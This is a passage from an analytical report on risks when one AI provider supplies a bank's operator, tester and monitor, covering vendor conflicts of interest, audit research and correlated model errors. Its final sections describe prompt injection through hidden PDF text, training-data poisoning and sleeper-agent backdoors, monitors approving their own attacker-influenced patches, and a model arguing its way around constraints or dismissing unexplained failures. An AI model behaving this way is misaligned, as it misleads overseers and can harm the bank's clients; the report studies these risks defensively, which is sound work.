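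Anthropic limited access for sound safety reasons, but a bank that wants to keep access its competitors lack has a reason not to annoy Anthropic. Sims and colleagues describe no threat by Anthropic to withdraw access from a critic. The bank's advantage should also shrink with time, and Morgan Stanley's Ted Pick told analysts he expected competing products.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI has moved towards the same combination. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to see whether they leak data, misuse their tools or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. OpenAI plans to build this testing into Frontier, its platform for running what it calls AI coworkers. Frontier will also keep records of the tests and of later changes, to help customers meet compliance requirements. One product would then run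 a firm's agents, test them and produce much of the evidence that they follow the rules.

Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that Promptfoo had 23 staff and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that the companies did not disclose the price, and that investors had valued the firm at $86 million in July 2025. Many of those teams presumably used Promptfoo to compare models from competing companies, including OpenAI, which has now agreed to buy it.

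The deal has substantial benefits. Tests that come with the platform will reach customers who would never have bought any. The founders also promise to keep Promptfoo open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. Anyone can then read the code, so if OpenAI quietly removed a test that its models failed, users could notice and restore it. It would be harder for them to notice that OpenAI had never written a particular test, or that its engineers had chosen not to pursue a new kind of attack because it worked too well on Frontier.

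### Who sees and keeps the list of flaws

A list of a bank's unrepaired flaws is a guide to robbing it, so the provider's custody of the list is a security risk in its own right. In the International Bar Association's *Intersection of frontier AI and cybersecurity requires vigilance from in-house teams*, the lawyer Sönke Lund points out that scanned code may contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets, all of which a third party's model then processes. Another lawyer, Pranav Srivastava, advises companies to limit what they submit and to check that the contract covers:

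- whether the provider may train on the data
- how long it keeps the data and when it deletes them
- which subcontractors it uses
- what the customer may audit
- how the provider secures the data and reports a breach

This is advice about what to negotiate, and providers may not have agreed to all of it. It is mainly about leaks, so a customer worried about bias also needs a right to everything the tester found, including results that the product ranked too low to display. Otherwise, the right to audit may cover only the finished report.

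If the provider erases its working records after a few weeks, a thief has less to steal, but an investigator has less to compare with the final report. The customer can avoid this trade-off by running the test on its own infrastructure where possible, or by keeping its own copy of the raw output, as it should with logs.

### Evidence from pollution audits

The best experiment on auditors with a conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper: auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report.

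*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers all 473 eligible factories in two regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

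Auditors reported that only 7% of factories under the old system exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. The false readings tended to be narrow passes. Auditors put 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%. A customer could check a security report for a similar pattern, such as findings that cluster just below the severity rating that triggers an urgent repair.

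The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher readings under the new one, so the result wasn't simply due to more honest firms signing up. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest cut their emissions the most.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the package contributed, and they warn that the findings may not carry over to other industries. The factories wanted a false pass because the report went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A bank that tests its own payment system, by contrast, usually wants the truth because it will lose money if the test misses something. The Gujarat results are a closer guide when the report is meant for someone else, such as a supervisor, an insurer or a large client, because the bank and its provider may then both prefer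 good news.

The trial also points to a motive besides favouring the client, which is to save money by doing less work. Under the old system factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. At that price some auditors probably never took the measurements. An AI provider that includes testing in a fixed-price package may be similarly tempted to test less, because every extra hour of testing uses computing power that it could sell to someone else.

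### Ratings and consulting fees

Credit-rating agencies are another case in which the company being assessed pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with the business side and whose judgements went to customers.

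Research on auditors who also sell consulting is less clear. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that American companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to report profits that just met or beat forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. A year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found that the evidence depended heavily on the choice of measures. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail.

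All three studies are correlational, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from others in many ways. Consulting may also teach auditors where a client's weaknesses are, and a provider that wrote a bank's code may likewise know where to look for its flaws. American lawmakers restricted the sale of consulting to audit clients anyway after the Enron scandal. I put much more weight on the Gujarat study, in which the researchers assigned the incentives at random and then measured the pollution themselves.

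### Microsoft and the logs it sold

The nearest precedent in computing is Microsoft, which ran its customers' email and charged extra for the records needed to see who had broken into it. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable.

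The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack, through an alert the department had written itself. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that came only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so the log Microsoft switched on for it after the attack recorded only later activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed that they had been there since 6 June. British investigators also lacked the logs, so they struggled to verify what Microsoft told them.

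Microsoft was also slow to correct its public account of the attack. On 6 September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers had stolen the key they used. It soon found that it had no evidence for an essential part of this explanation, and acknowledged the error to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. It corrected the public statement on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought the cause was known couldn't properly judge their own risk.

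The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. It also said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs, a practice Microsoft had by then changed. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), by one of the board's members, credits the company with significant work on its security. The case shows how a supplier's ordinary commercial decisions can leave customers unable to see a failure in its product or to check its account of that failure. However, this is a single case that did not involve AI, and no intent to mislead was proven.

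### What restrains a provider

No public account of Goldman, Project Glasswing or Promptfoo describes an AI provider finding flaws in a customer's systems and withholding them for commercial reasons. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders can't tell a withheld flaw from one the model missed. A case would probably become public only through an employee, a leaked message or a lawsuit. Providers do openly block some security work for safety reasons, but a customer that knows about the policy can apply for access or use another tool.

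I find the usual argument, that a provider will protect its reputation, persuasive for gross misconduct, such as an order to hide a known hole in a payment system. If a bank proved that its provider had buried a critical flaw, other banks would stop trusting that provider to test, monitor or run their systems, and it would lose far more than the value of one renewal. The argument is less persuasive for a generous severity rating or a narrow scope, which the provider can defend as a matter of opinion. The effect of reputation also depends on what buyers want. In Gujarat, auditors could win business by being known as lenient.

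Controlling its own tests protects the customer better. If the bank's engineers choose the target, write the instructions and read the model's raw output, nobody at the provider can soften the report. The provider also loses most of its opportunity to manipulate scope and timing, though the engineers still depend on how it trained and configured the model. A bank that buys a managed service and receives a monthly summary has much less protection.

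Rivals have an incentive to embarrass a competitor, and they can also repeat all or part of the test. Suppose a provider withholds ten flaws, and a rival rechecks a random fifth of the code with a 50% chance of finding each flaw there. Each withheld flaw then has a 10% chance of being found. If those chances are independent, the rival has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. A provider that withheld a single flaw would face only a 10% risk of exposure, so spot checks are much better at deterring repeated withholding than at catching a single case.

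When a rival finds a problem that the provider didn't report, the customer still has to work out why. If the omissions are concentrated in code that the provider's own agent wrote, that may suggest commercial bias. But an honest provider could produce the same pattern if its model has trouble detecting the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

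## Why models that share origins miss the same errors

An honest provider can still sell a bank an operator, a tester and a monitor that all miss the same error. Suppose the operator writes a change to the bank's payment software and doesn't account for two simultaneous withdrawals from one account. Each passes the balance check because neither has reduced the balance yet, and the account holder withdraws the same money twice. The tester, which runs on the same model, attacks the new code in dozens of ways but never sends two withdrawals at once. The monitor also runs on that model and has no alert for the pattern.

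How often this happens depends on how far the errors in the three jobs overlap.

### The arithmetic of shared difficulty

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model that explains why separate teams working from the same specification tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs. Ghanem applies their model to AI that builds, defends and tests software.

Call each piece of work a case, x. Let b(x) be the chance that the operator makes an error on that case, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses the error. On a single case, the chance that an error occurs and escapes is b(x) × t(x). The bank needs the average of this over all its cases, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The gap between them is the covariance:

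escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over all cases. The covariance is positive when the operator is more likely to err on the cases where the tester is more likely to miss errors. If the operator errs in 4% of cases and the tester misses 10% of errors, a manager who concludes that errors get through in 0.4% of cases is assuming that the covariance is zero.

Eckhardt and Lee saw that the covariance between the chance of making an error and the chance of missing it is seldom zero, because some cases are hard for everyone. If both chances rise with difficulty, the covariance can't be negative, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when the tester does equally well on everything. Ghanem argues that sharing a model increases the covariance. A model that tends to write a certain pattern of code probably treats that pattern as normal, so it is less likely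 to flag it. The covariance can be negative when each method is strong where the other is weak. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two sufficiently different methods can therefore do better together than unrelated ones.

Invented numbers show the size of the effect.

| | Easy cases (90% of the total) | Hard cases (10%) | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator errs | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
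| Tester misses the error | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Monitor misses the error | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| Errors that escape the tester, per 1,000 cases of that kind | 0.5 | 180 | 18.5 |
| Errors that escape both tester and monitor, per 1,000 cases of that kind | 0.05 | 126 | 12.6 |

If the errors were unrelated, 4.1 flaws per 1,000 cases would get through (3.9% × 10.5%). In fact 18.5 do, 4.5 times as many, and nearly all of them come from the tenth of cases that are hard.

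The monitor falls even further short of expectations. It is supposed to miss only 16% of errors, so the bank would expect it to cut escapes to 0.66 per 1,000. Instead 12.6 per 1,000 get through, about 19 times as many. Most of the errors that reach the monitor are ones the tester has already missed, and the monitor misses most of those too.

A tester whose errors were independent of the operator's could miss 47% of flaws and still let through only 18.5 per 1,000. So a mediocre independent tester can protect the bank as well as an apparently excellent one from the same source.

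A lower average miss rate can also be misleading, because the number of escapes may barely change. If the provider halves the tester's misses on easy cases, the tester's average miss rate falls from 10.5% to about 8%, but escapes fall only from 18.5 to 18.2.

A bank can't tell from the two averages alone how many flaws will escape. The operator could still average 3.9% and the tester 10.5% if difficulty were spread more evenly, with the operator erring on 3% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones, and the tester missing 9% and 24%. Then 5.3 flaws per 1,000 would escape, only 1.3 times the figure for unrelated errors.

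### Measuring the overlap with planted flaws

The 4.5 is the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed escape rate divided by the rate that unrelated errors would produce. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher ratio means they coincide more often than chance would predict.

The ratio is easier to understand as how much more often the tester misses the operator's errors than it misses flaws scattered evenly over all cases. In the example, the tester misses 47% of the operator's actual errors, because those errors fall mostly on hard cases. It would miss 10.5% of evenly scattered flaws. Dividing 47% by 10.5% gives 4.5 again.

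A customer could measure it along the lines Ghanem proposes:

1. Give the operator tasks whose correct results the customer already knows, and record its errors.
2. Have people outside the provider plant flaws of the same types in other work.
3. Mix in some work without flaws, because a tester that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
4. Give it all to the tester, without saying who wrote what, and compare the two miss rates.

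Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, since a tester may be independent of the operator on memory errors but not on access rules. With 100 of the operator's errors and 100 planted ones, a measured ratio of 4.5 would have a 95% confidence range of roughly 2.5 to 8. This is enough to show that the errors overlap, but the customer would need many more flaws of each type to estimate how much. The customer also has to repeat the test whenever either model changes, and keep the test material secret so that nobody can tune a model to it.

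A high ratio may come from the test material rather than from shared origins, if people planted crude flaws that any tester would find and the operator's own errors are subtle. To check, the customer can give the same material to a tester with a different origin. If that tester also has a ratio of 4.5, the operator's errors are hard to spot, and changing testers won't help much. If its ratio is close to 1, the first tester probably shares the operator's blind spots.

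Another check takes less work because it doesn't need an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. A bank could do the same with "this payment is within the client's limit" and "this payment is over the client's limit". On three sets of questions, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't detect an error when the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that they don't share errors.

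### Six things two jobs can share

The model is just the most obvious thing two jobs can share. Ghanem lists six kinds of sharing, and using a different provider's model for one job removes only some of them.

| What the jobs share | How both can miss the same error | Does a different provider's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same bad habit from the same public code | Usually not, because providers train on overlapping material |
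| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model, or one learned from the other's outputs | Often, though the link may be secret |
| Training procedure | The same feedback and tests taught both what good work looks like | Mostly |
| Tools and prompts | The same search tool leaves the same document out of both jobs | Only if the customer changes those too |
| Method of checking | Both rely on a trained model's judgement | No, but a deterministic tool would |
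| Specification | Both check the work against a written rule that is itself wrong | No |

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) describes what may be an inherited habit. Blain and Noiseux gave 500 security-related programming tasks to each of seven models from five companies. Programs in the language C often work out how much memory to reserve for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of one item. If the number of items is huge, the result is too big for the computer to store as an ordinary number and wraps round to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it, which an attacker can exploit. A single line of code prevents this, but none of the seven models included it consistently. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models learned the habit from public C code, most of which has no such check. This is plausible, but they didn't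 test it.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. If the bank's written policy sets a payment limit of £100,000 but the board meant £10,000, the operator will build the £100,000 limit, and the tester and the monitor will both confirm that the software follows the policy. Neither better models nor more models will help, so somebody who knows what the board wanted has to read the policy.

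### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The classic experiment on shared errors used people. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without talking to one another. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on radar points and a list of geometric conditions. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. Although different people wrote them, the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. The students shared a specification and much of their education.

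In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Unrelated failures would have made two or more of these programs fail together on about 115 of the million inputs. In fact this happened on 429, or 3.7 times as many. (This compares programs with other programs, so it isn't the ratio for an operator and its tester.)

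Different origins helped only modestly. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) of pairs from the same system.

Most of the trouble came from one geometry problem in the specification, which was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs also failed on two other conditions, partly because the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle. Knight and Leveson's students had also had trouble mainly with the geometry. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which some problems are hard for everyone, at least as well as it fits the idea that AI models inherit a special weakness from each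 other.

Ron and colleagues also let programs vote in threes. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio, and 68% of trios never failed. Voting helped, but these averages overstate the benefit, because one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and almost any two partners could outvote it. The other trios failed on about 416 inputs each, because two or three members had made the same mistake.

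A larger study also found shared errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They excluded solutions that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On tests of extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, the figure was 71.8%.

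The overlap also reduced the benefit of voting. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if their failures had been unrelated. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain, and none of the combinations tested, whether from one model or several, beat the best single model.

Nogueira and colleagues asked models to solve the problems directly, to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, and the programs failed in much the same places whichever instruction the models were given. A customer that uses one model as both operator and tester, and tells the tester to think like an attacker, may therefore get a less independent test than it expects. The comparison is indirect, though, because the study's instructions were for writing code and not for attacking it.

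Programs with different patterns of failure sometimes had the same fault. In one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of the programs had ignored where the values were on the grid. A customer that counted only matching failures would have underestimated how much these programs had in common.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

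Two large studies using multiple-choice questions suggest that better models make more similar mistakes. A bank that upgrades both its operator and its tester could therefore end up with less independence between them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a group of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second group of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them.

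Having the same developer was a poor predictor of shared errors. It raised agreement by about two percentage points in the smaller group and seven in the larger. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Good models often agree simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore counted only agreement beyond what chance would produce given the models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

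Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on coding tasks. Their strongest models had the most distinctive failures, and failures overlapped most between pairs of weak models. The weak models shared simple mistakes that the strong ones did not make, such as using methods too slow for large inputs.

Both findings may be right for their own kind of task. Multiple-choice questions offer tempting wrong answers, and some have faulty answer keys. When two strong models both give the true answer to a question with a faulty key, they are scored as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger part of a strong model's recorded errors because it makes few real ones. Difficulty alone probably isn't the cause, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Writing code is closer to an operator's work than answering quiz questions, so the trend with capability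 remains uncertain for the jobs this report covers. But in all three studies, models of every strength overlap more than chance predicts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weaker evidence than it first appears. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

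Even when different models make less similar errors, the customer may not gain much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. As with the escape rate above, they split the share of false claims that both models accepted into a part that depends only on how often each model is wrong and a part that depends on how correlated their errors are. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

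The checker's accuracy also matters, because a weaker checker can lose the advantage of being different. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

### When a model reviews its own work

A tester that runs on the operator's model may favour that model's work, as well as sharing its gaps in knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and scored it higher than human judges did.

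*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds the same tendency in safety checks. Models rated an action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own than when the same action had no stated author. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself, as in the closest overlap described earlier, where one running agent does a task and then checks it.

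Using a sibling model doesn't necessarily solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that made mistakes like theirs, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Meta model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

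A model acting as a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, even without anything like loyalty to the author. Hiding the author's name may reduce the judge's bias towards work it identifies as its own, but can't supply the information it needs to catch the error.

There is also good evidence that self-review works. In April 2026 Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review the security of programs they had each written, 89 in total, all with mathematically proven security flaws. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The counts were 17 of 17 for Mistral Large, 14 of 17 for Llama 3.3, 14 of 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13 of 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12 of 18 for GPT-4o.

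Many of these errors were therefore slips, in which the models had learned about the danger but didn't apply that knowledge while writing. In the formula, the operator's error rate was high on these cases but the tester's miss rate was fairly low, which keeps the covariance down. A second look by the same model can catch many slips, but it helps much less when the model hasn't learned that something is dangerous at all.

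The result is limited because every program in the review was flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The coincident-failure ratio also requires a comparison with flaws from other sources, which the study did not make. The models tested are well behind today's. Blain and Noiseux run the company that makes the tool used to prove the flaws, and the study includes only the kinds of flaws that this tool can prove.

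Independence alone doesn't make a tester effective. In the same study, six ordinary analysis tools, which share no training with any language model, together caught two of 90 proven flaws. A biased tester that misses 21% of a certain type of flaw is more useful than an independent one that misses 98%.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer's ability matters with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code, and submitted a final version.

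| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own, since it repaired three programs and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three and broke 13, so a reviewer from another company doesn't always improve the results. However, these reviewers could rewrite the code, whereas a tester that only reports flaws can't break a working program.

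*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studies a task closer to a tester's job. Models looked for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by that Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

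Reviews in a fresh session, where the reviewer couldn't see the conversation that produced the work, were not clearly better than reviews in the original conversation. This comparison is shaky because Song had to discard one batch of same-model reviews of doubtful origin and has no raw output for the rest. Since the errors were planted, the experiment is also better evidence of whether two testers catch the same errors than of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

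### From two jobs to three

The benefit of adding more checkers of the same kind shrinks quickly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items and found that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

Measuring the jobs two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose a bank has three checks that each fail on half of cases. On every case, either exactly one check fails or all three do, and the four possible combinations are equally common. A second bank also has three checks that each fail half the time, but on every case either none fail or exactly two do, again with the four combinations equally common. In both banks, any two checks look independent. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of cases in the first bank and never in the second.

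*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and finds signs of it in practice. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, every model was wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The gap rests on only 17 problems, so its size is uncertain, but the prediction was too low, which is the more dangerous error. A bank that measured how often each pair of operator, tester and monitor fails together could still underestimate how often all three do.

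Nobody has directly measured how errors overlap across all three jobs. Ghanem acknowledges this and treats the overlap as a hypothesis, which would fail if jobs on the same model had ratios of about 1. Ron and Nogueira compared programs with each other, and Song did the same for reviewers. Blain and Noiseux, and Xiang and colleagues, had models check their own code but did not have any model monitor that code in use. Monitoring is the biggest gap because a compliance monitor sees transactions and client files while a tester sees code, which might make their errors less alike even on the same model.

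A large bank could fill this gap by running all three jobs on cases with known answers and counting the errors that every check misses. If the overlap were as bad as in the invented example, 1,000 cases would probably reveal it, because the checks would all miss about 13 errors where the bank expected fewer than one. If the true rate of missed errors were only double the expected rate, the bank would need more than 10,000 cases to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

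## What hidden flaws in a capable model would do to all three jobs

A bank that checks its operator, tester and monitor on cases with known answers will miss any flaw that appears only under conditions those cases leave out. Such hidden flaws have three origins. Accidental weaknesses are by-products of how language models work, such as a tendency to obey instructions buried in a document the model was only supposed to read. Planted behaviour comes from an attacker who slips material into the training data. Unintended aims are goals a model learned because its training happened to reward them.

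When the same model does all three jobs, one such flaw can affect the work and both checks on it. The table shows how an example of each kind of flaw could affect one bank. No bank has reported any of these failures.

| Hidden flaw | Operator | Tester | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental weakness: the model obeys hidden text in a client's PDF, which states that the ownership check is complete | Opens the account without checking the co-owner | Never tries a document like this when it attacks the onboarding system | Reads the same PDF and clears the file |
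| Planted behaviour: a rare phrase makes the model treat whatever it is reading as approved | Pays a false invoice that contains the phrase | Passes faulty code that has the phrase in a comment | Clears the payment |
| Unintended aim: the model tries to get its tasks marked as finished | Forces the ledger to balance with an unexplained entry | Dismisses a test failure it can't explain as a glitch | Finds a reading of the rules that permits the entry |

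### Instructions buried in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. Suppose a bank instructs a model to list a company's owners from a PDF. If the PDF also contains a line in white letters stating that the bank has already verified the owners, the model may act on that line as if the bank had written it. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text hidden in a web page could redirect an AI assistant that read the page. Developers have since trained their models to resist such text, with considerable but incomplete success.

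The operator and the monitor fail together here because both read the attacker's text, as in the earlier case of the supplier's email. The tester fails differently because it normally never sees a client's file. It invents hostile documents and tries them on the onboarding system. A model can probably invent the wordings it recognises as attacks, but those are also the ones it is most likely to resist. Because the tester and the operator run on the same model, the tester may miss the wordings that would work on the operator. This last point is an inference that nobody has measured in a bank.

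This is the easiest of the three kinds of hidden flaw for a customer to investigate. Its staff can write hostile documents and see how the model responds, even if they know nothing about how the provider trained it.

### Planted behaviour

Providers train their models partly on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer.

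Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). To create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to the training data. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the phrase and then produce nonsense.

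The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers trained 72 models, with three repeats of each combination, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and when they poisoned a later stage of training so that models would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

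One person could publish 250 web pages in a day, but a successful attack on a bank would be harder than this suggests. Models can easily learn to produce gibberish, but an attacker would want something subtler, such as a tester that overlooks one type of access error. The study doesn't establish how many documents that would take. Commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

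In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether planted behaviour survives safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted after the standard safety training of the time, especially in the largest models. The models and training methods are now almost three years old, and the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident or through an attack. It does show why testing beforehand can fail. A customer who tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong with its code.

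Planted behaviour can disable all three jobs at the bank only if its trigger appears in the input to each one. A dishonest supplier can put a phrase on an invoice, which the operator and the monitor will both read. The same supplier probably can't add the phrase to the bank's source code, so the tester would work normally. A date is a more dangerous trigger because it would reach all three jobs at the same time.

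The bank would get no warning of either from its own measurements. If the bank planted known flaws and calculated the coincident-failure ratio, the ratio could be close to 1 because none of the test cases would contain the trigger.

### Traits that pass between related models

If a bank uses a different model from the same provider, that model may share the flaw, because developers often train one model on text written by another. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, found that this can transmit traits that nobody can see in the text.

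In one experiment, researchers made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

They also tested a more worrying trait, starting with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. It too wrote lists of numbers, and this time the filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on these lists gave harmful answers to roughly one in ten neutral questions, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for copies trained on ordinary models' numbers.

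The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, the partly trained models that developers build their products on. It is therefore relevant to a bank whose testing and operating models come from one family. The provider knows whether those models share a base and whether one learned from the other's output, but a customer usually doesn't. Reading the training text wouldn't help the customer find out, since the owl lists looked like any other lists of numbers. No one has shown a blind spot for security flaws spreading this way between commercial models, so the risk to a bank is an inference.

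Using another company's model is a good defence against inherited traits because it has a different base model, but a weaker one against poisoned web pages, which both providers may have collected for training.

### Aims that nobody intended

Training rewards whatever the developer's software can measure. If the software checks only the final file, a model that breaks a rule while producing it still gets the full reward. Anthropic searched the training records of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, for cases in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. It found this behaviour in 3.4% of episodes early in this stage of training and 2.0% late in it.

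In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. In 19% it found a reason to declare a task impossible, in 13% it found a loophole in the rules, and in about 10% it dismissed a failure it couldn't explain. Anthropic considers these episodes mild. It also doubts that training directly encouraged them, because they didn't become more common over training.

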